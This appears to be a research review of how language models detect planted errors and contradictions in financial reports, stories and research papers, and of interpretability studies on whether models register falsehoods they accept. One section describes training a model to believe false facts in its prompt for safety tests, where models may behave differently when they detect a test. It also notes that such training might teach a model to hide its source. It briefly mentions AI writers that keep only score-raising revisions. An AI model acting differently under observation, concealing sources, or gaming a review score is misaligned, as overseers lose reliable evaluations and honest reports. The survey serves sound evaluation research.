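Gokul and colleagues varied the length of the false passage, not of the whole set. Llama caught 61.8% of contradictions when the passage had at most 50 words and 53.4% when it had 151 to 200. A longer passage repeats and elaborates the false claim, which may make the claim seem more credible, though it might also be expected to make the claim easier to notice. Most of the models also caught contradictions of important statements more often than of minor ones, much as people catch more errors in a main clause than in a subordinate one.

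### Research reports and bond prospectuses

The largest differences in error detection between short and long documents come from a financial benchmark. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 973 Chinese financial documents, plus 24 much longer ones of 32,000 to 120,000 words. GPT-4o planted the errors, and five financial experts checked them. The errors ranged from impossible dates such as 31 April to totals that don't add up. Each model tested had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

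The team's F1 scores combine precision (the share of a model's flags that are right) with recall, another name for the hit rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the best F1 that any model achieved on some of the document types.

| Document type | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Industry research reports | 59.7% |
| Stock research reports | 58.1% |
| Regulatory documents | 50.0% |
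| Tender announcements | 44.6% |
| Legal documents | 29.2% |
| Company bylaws | 16.7% |
| Listing prospectuses | 14.8% |
| Bond prospectuses | 9.5% |

He and colleagues attribute the decline to length, since the research reports are the shortest documents and the last three types are the longest. However, the kind of error also varied with the type of document. The team tended to plant wrong dates, calculations and units in research reports, and conflicting clauses, wrong legal references and ambiguous wording in contracts and legal documents. Some of these errors were much harder to find than others, with GPT-4o's F1 at 81.1% for wrong units and zero for ambiguous wording. The researchers also suggest that models did well on regulatory documents because their training data contained similar regulations.

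F1 also falls in longer documents because they have more true sentences that a model can flag by mistake. The long documents contain about as many errors as the others (3.5 on average, compared with 4.2) but nearly 16 times as many words.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Across the main set, the open model Qwen3-14B found 37.5% of the errors, and 50.8% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 43%. If it found the same share of errors in the long documents and raised false flags at the same rate per word, it would find 1.3 errors and raise about 24 false flags per document, for an F1 of about 9%. That is close to the best result for bond prospectuses, even though the calculation assumes the model is no worse at telling errors from correct sentences. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that length reduces sensitivity, but they show that a user would have to sort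 through many false flags.

Some of the longest documents may also have exceeded the models' context windows. The published settings give the Qwen models a window of 32,768 tokens. A fairer test would plant an error on one page of a prospectus and show the model that page by itself, within its chapter, and within the whole document. The model's hit rate and false flags on that page could then be compared across the three lengths.

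Two finance students who checked 100 of these documents found around half the errors, and more than 80% of their flags were right. GPT-4o found more of the errors (67.1% across the main set), but only 37.8% of its flags were right.

### Splitting the text

He and colleagues tested five models on whole documents and on documents split into short pieces, asking either for all types of error at once or for one type per request. According to their table, when the request covered all types, splitting raised the average share of errors found from 28.5% to 38.0%, as expected if length is the problem. But precision fell from 36.9% to 14.6%, and F1 from 30.6% to 20.1%.

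These figures may belong to a different condition. The paper concludes that asking for all error types at once always gave a better F1 than asking for one at a time, but its table shows this only for whole documents and shows the reverse for split ones. If the two column headings for split documents are swapped by mistake, the table agrees with the conclusion, and splitting made much less difference. It raised the share of errors found only from 28.5% to 29.4% and lowered precision from 36.9% to 32.2%. Splitting lowered F1 under either reading.

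Splitting a document can hide a contradiction. Suppose a twenty-page biography gives Darwin's birth year as 1809 on page 2 and says on page 15 that he turned fifty in the year *Origin* came out, 1869. A model given two pages at a time never receives both statements together. If a document is split into ten pieces and two conflicting statements fall at random places in it, they land in the same piece only about one time in ten. The model can still catch 1869 if the right date is part of its stored knowledge, so splitting interferes less with detecting knowledge conflicts. But most facts in a company's prospectus are not part of that knowledge. In one of the benchmark's examples, a document gives the growth in rail passenger numbers as 10.9%, while a table further on gives 5.7%.

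Overlapping pieces help only when the two statements are close together. Comparing every piece with every other would bring distant statements together, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Gokul and colleagues point out that 20 documents form 190 pairs, and that some contradictions appear only when three documents are read together. Checking every group of three would take 1,140 comparisons. Each comparison can also produce a false alarm.

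Isolated statements can also seem to conflict when they don't. For example, a sentence saying that the king is dead and a later one in which he speaks are consistent if a witch revived him in between. Sclar and colleagues tested a small model that compared every pair of sentences in a story without seeing the rest of the text. It correctly judged whether a story had a plot hole for 53% of the short stories, barely better than chance, and gave a fully correct answer, including the plot hole's location, for only 4%.

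When models can see the whole text, the distance between two conflicting passages may not matter much. Most of the models that Gokul and colleagues tested did about as well or slightly better when the conflicting documents were far apart. Claude 3 Sonnet's hit rate was 18.8 percentage points higher in that case, but the gap almost disappeared when it was prompted to reason step by step. Gokul and colleagues do not explain this advantage. A set of short documents is also a much easier test than a 70,000-word prospectus.

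### Longer reasoning

Reasoning before answering helped greatly on the financial documents. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B found 33.7% of the errors, up from 19.1%, and 49.2% of its flags were correct, up from 16.0%. Qwen3-14B also improved on both measures. Both models therefore got better at telling errors from correct sentences, rather than just flagging more sentences.

Further reasoning helped much less. On the short stories, o1's accuracy was 71% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 73% with extended thinking, but the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% without it.

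OpenAI's o3-mini did much worse on the long stories when it used more reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 53% at the lowest setting to 45% at the highest, and its score for fully correct answers fell from 46% to 7%. Just over half the stories were clean, and accepting a clean story counts as fully correct, so a score of 7% means that o3-mini wrongly reported errors in at least 85% of the clean stories. Sclar and colleagues observed that when reasoning models mistakenly identify a possible error, they often persist with it. A longer story contains more details that a model could mistake for errors.

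Asking models to think step by step had different effects on different models. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it raised the share of contradictions caught from 29.6% to 56.6% with about the same rate of false alarms, so sensitivity rose from about 1.1 to 1.8. For Llama 3.3-70B, the share caught fell from 53.5% to 19.8%, which Gokul and colleagues count as a loss. But Llama's false alarms also fell, from about 57 of the 700 clean sets to 3. Its sensitivity was about 1.5 before and 1.8 after, though the second figure is rough because it is based on three false alarms. The request seems to have made Llama much less likely to flag a contradiction, whether or not one was present, without making it worse at recognising them.

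### A second look

When a model reviews a document it has just written, the whole earlier conversation is still in its context window. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether removing that conversation helps the model find errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. One script, for example, credited an Anthropic protocol to OpenAI. The model then reviewed each piece under four conditions.

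| Who reviewed the piece | Errors found | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh session with only the piece | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| The original session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| A fresh session with the piece and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The original session, a second time | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). So the earlier conversation had little measurable effect on the first review. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over a single review, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that the advantage came from the first of three runs and excluding one run whose records could not be verified.

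Even the comparison with the second review is confounded by language, because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the original sessions wrote theirs in Korean. This could have affected both the quality of the reviews and the automatic scoring, which compared them with Korean descriptions of the errors. Song did not include pieces without planted errors.

Tan and colleagues tested two other kinds of repetition on ContraDoc. In one, the model judged each document several times and the majority verdict counted. In the other, the model saw the document and its first answer again, and could keep or change that answer. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published rates.

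| Procedure | GPT-4o: hits / false alarms | GPT-4o: d′ | Llama 3.2-90B: hits / false alarms | Llama 3.2-90B: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 76.3% / 39.9% | 0.97 | 61.6% / 25.4% | 0.96 |
| Majority of several passes | 78.7% / 29.7% | 1.33 | 61.2% / 33.9% | 0.70 |
| Review of its own answer | 67.0% / 14.4% | 1.50 | 26.7% / 11.9% | 0.56 |

Both procedures made GPT-4o better at telling flawed documents from clean ones and made Llama worse. When GPT-4o reviewed its answers, it withdrew mostly false alarms, but Llama also withdrew more than half of its correct detections. Song found that a second review in the same session doesn't help, but in that test Claude was searching the whole piece for errors again, whereas GPT-4o was deciding whether to keep a verdict it had already given.

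Deleting the sentences a model quoted and asking again found more of the planted errors, but it also gives the user more text to check. On the original ContraDoc documents, it raised the average number of sentences GPT-4o quoted from 2.1 to 6.4. When the model then had to narrow down its list, it quoted only 2.3 sentences on average but kept just over a third of the gain in planted sentences found.

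Having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each plot hole it had reported separately, in a second pass, lowered its accuracy on the short stories from 76% to 74%. On the long stories, the second pass raised the share of fully correct answers from 35% to 50%, but a model that never reported a plot hole would have scored 51%.

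## Finding planted and real errors in research papers

Research papers are harder to check than most documents. They are long and coherent, so nearly everything around a false claim seems to support it. They are specialised, so a model may not have learned the fact that would expose an error. Their authors also write to persuade, and usually try to answer objections in advance. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites controlled studies in which even expert human reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended accepting the flawed papers.

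Journals and conferences have begun to use language models in peer review, so several teams have planted errors in papers to measure how many AI reviewers catch.

### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, ranging from faulty statistics to conclusions that generalise too far. A first set proved too easy for the models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text instead of altering it. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. The table shows results for seven of the eleven systems. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial review tools.

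| System | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. Even the best system made more than 400 comments that matched no planted error, and nobody checked whether those were right. Some probably identify real faults in the original papers, and others may be false alarms. GPT-5.5 could be better than Reviewer3 at telling errors from sound statements, or it could just comment more often. The number of comments can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.5 made fewer comments with high reasoning than without, yet caught slightly more errors.

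Experts would have to judge thousands of comments to settle this fully. An easier test would be to run the unaltered papers through the same systems and count how often each one flags the original version of a sentence that Litvak later changed. That would give a false-alarm rate for the same places in the text.

Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the general-purpose models alone caught 91. Pooling helps because the systems miss different errors, but their misses are correlated. If the misses were independent, the chance of all eleven systems missing a given error would be less than 1 in 6,000, but all eleven missed seven of the 100. Pooling also gives the user more to read, since the eleven systems made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates.

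Running the same model three times caught no additional errors in Litvak's test. But repetition did help in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), where a review system caught 28% of planted contradictions with one review and 41% with four, possibly because the prompt told the model to choose a few points to focus on, so each review could choose different ones. Litvak's systems averaged between 12 and 70 comments per paper, which leaves less for a second run to add.

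### Errors made by deleting text

All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. Litvak removed one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and its assurance that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a careful reader would ask whether the authors had tried many analyses and reported only those that worked, but no system flagged this possibility.

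A deletion leaves no false word for a model to rate as unlikely or check against its stored knowledge. To detect the deletion, the model has to compare the paper with what such a paper should contain. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models were bad at identifying text removed from a document, even when they were also given the original.

It is also debatable how often a reviewer should raise such omissions. Many sound studies have no preregistration, so a system that raised every omission would make a lot of unhelpful comments.

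The result is more encouraging for false statements. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions, so each error that Litvak made by altering text was caught by at least one system.

### Why the best hit rates range from 27% to 81%

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review), half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three copies of each paper and normally planted four errors in each copy: one in the mathematics, one in a number, one in the description of a cited work, and one of a more general kind, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the results.

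Teo and colleagues made 1,164 faulty copies of 257 AI papers, with one contradiction in each. Xi and colleagues planted errors that undermined a paper's key claims and asked models to list the passages most likely to contain an error. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) used 115 papers with one logical error each and counted an error as caught only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses.

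| Test | Errors per faulty copy | Best hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 4 | 81% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 4 | 71% |
| Litvak | 10 | 71% |
| Teo and colleagues | 1 | 41%, with four reviews |
| Xi and colleagues | 1 | 39%, with ten passages named |
| Fang and colleagues | 1 | 27% |

The tests with several errors per copy have the highest detection rates. Differences in the kinds of error, the models and the prompts are a more likely explanation than models looking harder for errors after finding one. When Zubeldia and colleagues tested models on astrophysics papers, catching one error did not strongly predict catching another in the same paper.

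Errors are easier to catch when the paper contains the evidence against them. In one astrophysics paper, the researchers changed "14 dwarf spheroidal galaxies" in the abstract to 140, but a table still listed 14. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors in this field but only 18% of the errors about cited works. A model can catch those only if it knows the cited work or looks it up.

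Skepthical, the team's own review system, retrieves and reads cited papers. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 29%. In machine learning, however, GPT-5.5 caught 58% without looking anything up, and Skepthical caught 53%. Anyone familiar with the field could reject 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. The models also caught more of the errors that seemed to require reading the cited paper in machine learning than in astrophysics, so they probably knew the machine learning literature better.

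An error's importance to the paper also affects whether it is caught. Teo and colleagues mapped how each paper's statements depended on one another and counted the links between each contradiction and a main claim. With four reviews, their system caught 73% of contradictions in the main claims but only 21% of those four links away. People likewise catch more errors in a main clause than in a passing detail. But some of the minor changes may have been impossible to catch. One contradiction changed several experimental settings, such as two steps to five, which a reader could recognize as wrong only if the paper gave the original values elsewhere.

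Detection rates can differ widely between models given the same prompt. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to request a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. The tests with lower rates mostly used weaker models. Xi and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the system that scored 27% in Fang and colleagues' test runs on a small model with 8 billion parameters.

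Teo and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the review system around it. When they replaced the GPT model in an older system with Claude Sonnet 4, the system's hit rate rose from 6% to 16%. They credit this gain to the model, but they also stopped the system from cutting long papers short, so some of the gain may have come from reading more of the paper. Their own system, which uses the same Claude model but reads the paper in three passes, caught 28% with one review.

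### Asking for a review and asking for errors

A reviewer has to judge originality, importance and clarity as well as correctness, so a model asked for a review may do little checking for errors. Xi and colleagues cite an early study by Liu and Shah (2023), in which models such as GPT-4 struggled to find flaws planted in 13 papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked specifically for errors.

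Zubeldia and colleagues compared three prompts. The first was a one-sentence request for a referee report. The second was a 471-word instruction to check citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency. The third gave nearly 6,000 words of instructions on how to make these checks. The first figure in each cell below is the hit rate on the faulty astrophysics papers. The second is the share of the model's flags on unaltered copies that judges called clearly false.

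| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 61% / 9% | 37% / 1% | 12% / 7% |
| 471 words | 69% / 17% | 53% / 19% | 21% / 27% |
| About 6,000 words | 61% / 3% | 53% / 5% | 37% / 6% |

Naming the kinds of error to look for raised the hit rate of all three models, but it also raised the share of their flags that were wrong. This looks at least partly like a lower threshold for flagging. With the longest prompt, Claude and Gemini caught far more errors than with the single-sentence prompt, and the share of wrong flags stayed low. On the machine-learning papers, though, both longer prompts raised that share for every model. The share of wrong flags is not a false-alarm rate, so these results don't give a value for sensitivity (d′).

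The prompt can also determine whether a model uses the tools it has. Zubeldia and colleagues let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run programs. With the single-sentence prompt, it wrote no programs to check the astrophysics papers and caught 29% of the errors. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 programs and caught 61%.

A model can also find an error but leave it out of its review. Fang and colleagues' system logs claims, questions and findings as it reads a paper, then writes its review from the log. Some of the errors missing from its reviews were in the log, but the researchers attribute most failures to other causes, such as overlooked numerical inconsistencies.

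### Wrong numbers in a review

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, tested whether errors affect the score a reviewer gives. They took 60 recent AI papers and changed either one or five results in the prose so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. In other versions, they deleted the same five numbers, or removed the experiments section and every table. Three Claude models reviewed the papers and scored them from 0 to 100, where 50 meant a typical conference submission.

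| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews quoting a wrong number, one planted | 57% | 62% | 72% |
| Reviews quoting a wrong number, five planted | 93% | 92% | 98% |
| Points lost, one wrong number | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Points lost, five wrong numbers | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Points lost, same five numbers deleted | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Points lost, experiments and tables removed | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
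| Average gap between two reviews of an unchanged paper | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the reviewers found the errors but that their scores barely reflected them. However, the researchers counted any mention of a planted value in a review's summary, weaknesses or questions as quoting the error, and a reviewer can quote a number without noticing that it is wrong. For example, a review would count if its summary repeated as fact that a method reached 84.8% accuracy when the true figure is 81.8%.

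Between 6% and 14% of reviews of the unaltered papers happened to contain one of the values planted in the other versions, so coincidence can't explain the high rates. It would be more informative to know how often those reviews quoted the *true* values of the same five numbers. If they did so about as often as the other reviews quoted the planted values, the high rates would only show that reviews tend to repeat a paper's results.

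The models can recognise these errors when the task is easier. In a pilot that showed them the altered and unaltered versions side by side, they preferred the unaltered one in 88% to 94% of cases. The reasons they gave involved comparing the versions and checking the arithmetic. But seeing both versions shows a model exactly which numbers to question, and a reviewer with only one version doesn't have that help.

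The small effect on scores doesn't show that the reviewers missed the errors, either. Haiku's average score hardly changed even when the paper had no experiments section and no tables, so its scores would be a poor sign of whether it had noticed a few wrong digits. A reviewer could also notice a wrong number but reasonably consider it easy to fix. Counting the reviews that explicitly point out a contradiction would test detection better.

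Either way, the scores are a poor guide for an AI system that writes papers and keeps only the revisions that raise its score, because correcting a single wrong number would be unlikely to raise it.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes authors make. People who rated 50 of Teo and colleagues' contradictions found that 34% did not follow naturally from the surrounding sentences, which could make them easier to spot.

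Teo and colleagues also tested their system on 211 papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv with a comment explaining why. In 26% of cases, its reviews raised a problem similar to the one the authors gave, and in 16% they raised exactly the same problem. The 26% figure may be too generous. One author had withdrawn a paper because of a flaw in Lemma 9, and the review said only that Lemmas 7 and 9 lacked convincing support, which counted as similar but not exact. Half of the papers were in mathematics, while the system was designed for machine-learning papers.

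In the researchers' tables, a system called AI Reviewer caught 6.5% of the planted contradictions and 9% to 14% of these real errors, depending on how strict the scoring was. This contradicts their claim that every system did worse on the real errors, though their own system did. The comparison is also uneven because an error that leads authors to withdraw a paper is usually more serious than a changed setting.

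These tests count how many known errors a system finds, but its other objections might also be right. Skepthical raised 205 flags on the 30 unaltered papers in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, and the judges called only about seven of the flags clearly false. This suggests that published preprints contain many faults that a careful reader could find.

But the judges were mostly other models, not human experts, and the figure of seven leaves out flags the judges considered ambiguous. The judges also agreed much less about general objections (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58) than about whether a review had caught a planted error (about 0.9). Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these flags were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

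People did check some unplanted errors in Nguyen and Bagci's study. AI agents had revised drafts of papers using real research data, adding or changing 1,192 numbers. Two models recalculated a random sample of 300 from the raw data and agreed that 13 were wrong. Members of the research team then recalculated 122 of the 300, including all the suspect ones, and found 16 errors. An auditing agent based on Opus 5.5 had caught 9 of these, with 3 false alarms, counting only numbers it rated at least 50% likely to be wrong. With a cutoff of 6%, it caught 12 but raised 10 false alarms.

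### Checks that do not depend on noticing

A program can check a number even if no one suspects the number is wrong. In PaperAnchor, the tool described in Nguyen and Bagci's paper, an AI agent writes a short piece of code for every number it adds or changes. The code calculates the number from the raw data, and the tool compares the result with the number in the text. On the same sample, this method caught 14 of the 16 errors. One was a result of −3.05% that an agent had rounded to −3.0%. The Opus agent had considered that number only 5% likely to be wrong.

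The method also flagged 27 numbers that people had found correct, often because the code calculated the wrong quantity or took its figure from a written note. Such mistakes in the code can also hide an error. One draft gave the number of data series as 14, but there were only 12 because two were variants of others. The code also counted 14, so the method did not flag the number.

Checks are most useful when they run automatically. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors across 24 drafts and had Sonnet 5.5 revise them. It left an average of 3.1 errors per draft with no check and 3.0 when the check was optional. When the check ran after every edit, no planted errors remained. Similarly, Claude Code could have downloaded the papers cited in Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics preprints, but it never did.

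Automatic checks still need someone or something to select what to check. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, Skepthical's numerical module identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that the full review caught. It did not select the other nine for checking. Its mathematical module identified only 7 of 31 mathematical errors. Other models in the system found most of the mathematical errors by reading the paper as a whole.

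Formal proof checking goes further because it covers every step of an argument. Someone translates a mathematical proof into a precise language, and a program accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. In 2012, after about six years of work, a team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier finished checking the Feit–Thompson theorem this way. The theorem is a result in algebra whose original proof fills about 250 pages.

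A proof checker is no more likely to accept a false step when the surrounding text is coherent or written by experts. It also rejects a proof with a missing step, whereas every system in Litvak's test overlooked some of the deletions. But people still have to check that the formal statement of a theorem means what its authors intended, just as they have to check that code counts the right data series. Most claims in a psychology paper, such as those about what a questionnaire measures, have no formal proof to check.

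## Whether a model registers a falsehood it does not report

When a model lets a false claim pass, its answer rarely shows whether the model missed the falsehood or registered it without saying so. Researchers who can download the model can also examine the numbers it computes while reading. They have found signs that models register some of the falsehoods they go along with, but several of these signs have other explanations.

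### Probes and lenses

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. They record the activity for many statements labeled true or false, then fit the probe to separate the two groups. If the probe also works on new statements, the activity contains information that correlates with truth.

Yang and colleagues trained probes to tell texts with conflicting passages from consistent ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC exceeded 0.85 for most kinds of conflict, meaning a probe had more than an 85% chance of scoring a conflicting text higher than a consistent one (guessing would give 50%). Yet the model correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions whose texts contained misinformation. The researchers conclude that the model detects conflicts but fails to resolve them. However, a probe can use any difference between the two groups, and GPT-5 wrote some of the conflicting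 passages, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise GPT-5's style.

A lens translates the activity in a middle layer into words, without labelled examples. At the last layer, a model multiplies its activity by a table of numbers, called the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens multiplies a middle layer's activity by the same table. Early layers represent information differently from the last one, so the words the lens produces there may have nothing to do with the text.

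The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for this difference. As *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) explains, researchers first estimate how a small change in the middle layer would alter the final layer, averaged over many texts and positions. *Silent Dissent* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is:

token scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is the activity in the middle layer, J is the average effect on the final layer, norm is a rescaling step, and W is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens uses the same formula without J.

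Finding a readable signal in a model does not prove that the model uses it, just as a large N400 does not prove that a person has recognised an error. To find out whether it does, researchers change the signal and check whether the answer changes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a pattern of activity that the logit lens translates into words such as "Nope" and "Wait". Models detected more errors as the researchers strengthened this pattern. The pattern therefore influences what models flag, though strengthening it may also make them more likely to object to correct statements.

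### The right name behind a wrong answer

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used the Jacobian lens on Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. They paired each of 25 facts with a falsehood and presented each falsehood in five ways. One version presupposed the falsehood, for example by asking in Italian how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has. The others asserted it openly, attributed it to an invented source, presented it as something everyone agreed on, or put it in a leading question.

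An answer counted as right if it gave the true name, here Paris. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly. In 25 of those cases, the true name was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in at least one of layers 19 to 29 of the model's 32 layers.

| How the prompt presented the falsehood | Wrong answers (of 25) | True name readable inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposed | 18 | 18 |
| Stated as a premise | 3 | 3 |
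| Attributed to an invented source | 3 | 1 |
| Presented as the general view | 4 | 2 |
| Leading question | 1 | 1 |

The model also answered all 20 control prompts with true premises correctly.

The difference between 18 errors and 3 is large, but presupposing the falsehood may not be its only cause. The paper describes the question as identical in all five versions, but also explains that the presupposed version asks about something else while the others ask for the truth. A model asked for the capital of France has to name a city, but one asked for London's population can answer without mentioning France, and that would count as an error. A fairer comparison would state openly that London is the capital of France and then ask for London's population.

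The readable names are also weaker evidence than they seem, because "Paris" may appear only through its association with the words "capital of France", whether or not the text says anything false. The lens might show "Paris" just as often for "How far is London from the capital of France?", which contains no error. Davide and Collovà do not report such a baseline for the lens, but they do report that, in an early layer, it showed the names of several competing painters for a question about the *Mona Lisa*. Related names can evidently be active in a model that has not determined which one is right.

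Their probe addresses this problem better. They trained it on 640 prompts about other facts, in pairs that differed only in whether the name was correct. It worked best at the tenth layer, where it classified 77% of new prompts correctly. It flagged 18 of the 29 falsehoods that had misled the model, but also 4 of the 20 true premises, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. So the model's activity carried some information about truth when the model answered wrongly, but less than the figure of 25 out of 29 suggests.

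### Removing the false name

Davide and Collovà then tested whether the false name was suppressing the true one. For the 25 prompts with a readable trace, they removed the pattern of model activity for the false name, such as "London", from layers 19 to 29. Two people judged the new answers without knowing which treatment had produced them. Removing this pattern corrected 11 answers and made three worse. Removing a random pattern corrected none. Removing the pattern for the true name changed 12 answers but also corrected none, so disturbing the model's activity does not by itself explain the improvement.

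This shows that the false name influenced the answer and that the model could often give the true one without it, but not that the model had recognised the falsehood. Reducing the influence of "London" makes the prompt more like a plain question about the capital of France, which a model can answer without having noticed a conflict.

Removing the pattern that the *probe* used restored none of the true names. The researchers conclude that a probe can read information that does not control the model's answer. But they removed the pattern only from layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was about 61%, not from the tenth layer, where the probe worked best. The model may have used the information in earlier layers, or may hold it in more than one form.

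Like Qwen3.5-9B in the tests by Chen and colleagues, Minerva may have registered the conflict and answered anyway, or it may have had the right name available without comparing it with the name in the prompt.

### Words for "false"

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for words that mean "false" or "wrong" rather than for the missing answer. These words are not part of the claim's topic, so association is less likely to explain their appearance.

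The researchers wanted a model that would treat as true any statement placed between two markers labelled "facts" in its prompt. Such a model could help in safety tests, where a model may behave differently if it detects the test. The false statements included claims that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995 and that light travels more slowly than sound.

Before any special training, Qwen3-8B usually named the prompt as its source when it went along with a false fact. In one test, it acted on the false fact in 30% of its responses, and in 8% of all responses it did so without attributing the fact to the prompt. When an answer begins "according to the provided facts", the user can tell that the model is relying on the text, even though the model doesn't call the claim false.

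The team used the Jacobian lens to see whether the model had also registered the falsehood. At each layer, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were on a list of English and Chinese words for falsity, error and confusion. They did this just after the false fact, before asking the model about it. Averaged over layers 16 to 28, the count was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones.

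This is better evidence of registration than the names inside Minerva, because true facts in the same position produced almost no signal. The signal also appeared before the model began to answer. But the result is an average, so it does not show how many of the false facts produced a signal. The word list also includes "confusing" and "misunderstanding", so some of the signal may be a response to the statement's oddness rather than its falsity. Each false fact was a single sentence with almost nothing around it, so the result does not show whether the signal would also appear in a long, coherent document.

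### Training on coherent false documents

Sutradhar and Roger next trained Qwen3-8B on hundreds of documents for each of about 1,000 facts, most of them false. Each document, such as a news article or textbook passage, began with the fact between the markers and treated it as true. For comparison, they trained other models without the markers, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. The table shows the average number of falsity words that the lens found after a fact between the markers.

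| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | True | 0.007 |
| Before training | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on many facts | True, not used in training | 0.010 |
| Trained on many facts | False, not used in training | 0.013 |
| Trained on one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |

The model trained on many facts showed almost no signal even for falsehoods that were not included in that training, so it must have learned something general about how to treat statements between the markers. The signal also weakened for statements without markers. When another set of false statements was placed in the prompt without markers, the count fell from 1.74 before training to between 0.31 and 0.34 afterwards. With markers, it fell from 1.46 to nearly zero.

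Training might have changed how the model represents falsity, so a lens fitted to the original model could no longer detect it. The researchers therefore fitted a new lens to each trained model, but still found almost no difference between true and false facts inside the markers.

A weak signal does not guarantee that a model will keep asserting a false fact. When a user challenged the claims twice, the trained models still asserted them at the end of about half the conversations (47% to 55%), compared with 0.6% for the original model. In the model trained only on documents, the strength of the signal for a particular fact did not predict whether the model would keep asserting it. After further training that rewarded the model for using a fact without naming the prompt, the model more often gave up facts that had a stronger signal. The researchers acknowledge that this training could also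 have taught the model to hide its source without accepting the fact.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined which features of training documents affect whether a model accepts a falsehood. They usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents about one false fact, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For this comparison, they started with poor documents that contradicted the invented account in places, supported it only vaguely, and had blanks in place of names. Claude then improved one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the account, or having them support it more directly, greatly increased how often the model accepted the falsehood. Making them more realistic mattered much less. Replacing the people and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, had no strong effect.

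### Coherence in training and in the prompt

These training documents are consistent in that thousands of separate texts agree on the same invented account, which is closer to repeated confirmation than to coherence within one text. Training also changes a model's stored knowledge, while reading a prompt does not. A model that has learned from 40,000 documents that cakes bake at 450°F may have little knowledge left that conflicts with a recipe giving that temperature, whereas a model that only reads a coherent false document still has knowledge that conflicts with it.

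The evidence on coherent text in prompts is limited and doesn't follow the same pattern. Slocum and colleagues pasted a detailed account of the false fact, several paragraphs long, into the prompt. This persuaded the model less than the best of 20 prompts that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. Sutradhar and Roger rewrote their one-sentence facts as news articles or policy documents. The fuller text made their model more likely to say where the claim came from. Before the further training stage, it used these facts without naming the prompt in about 40% of responses, down from 77% with single sentences. Both results concern what the models wrote, not whether they registered the falsehood.

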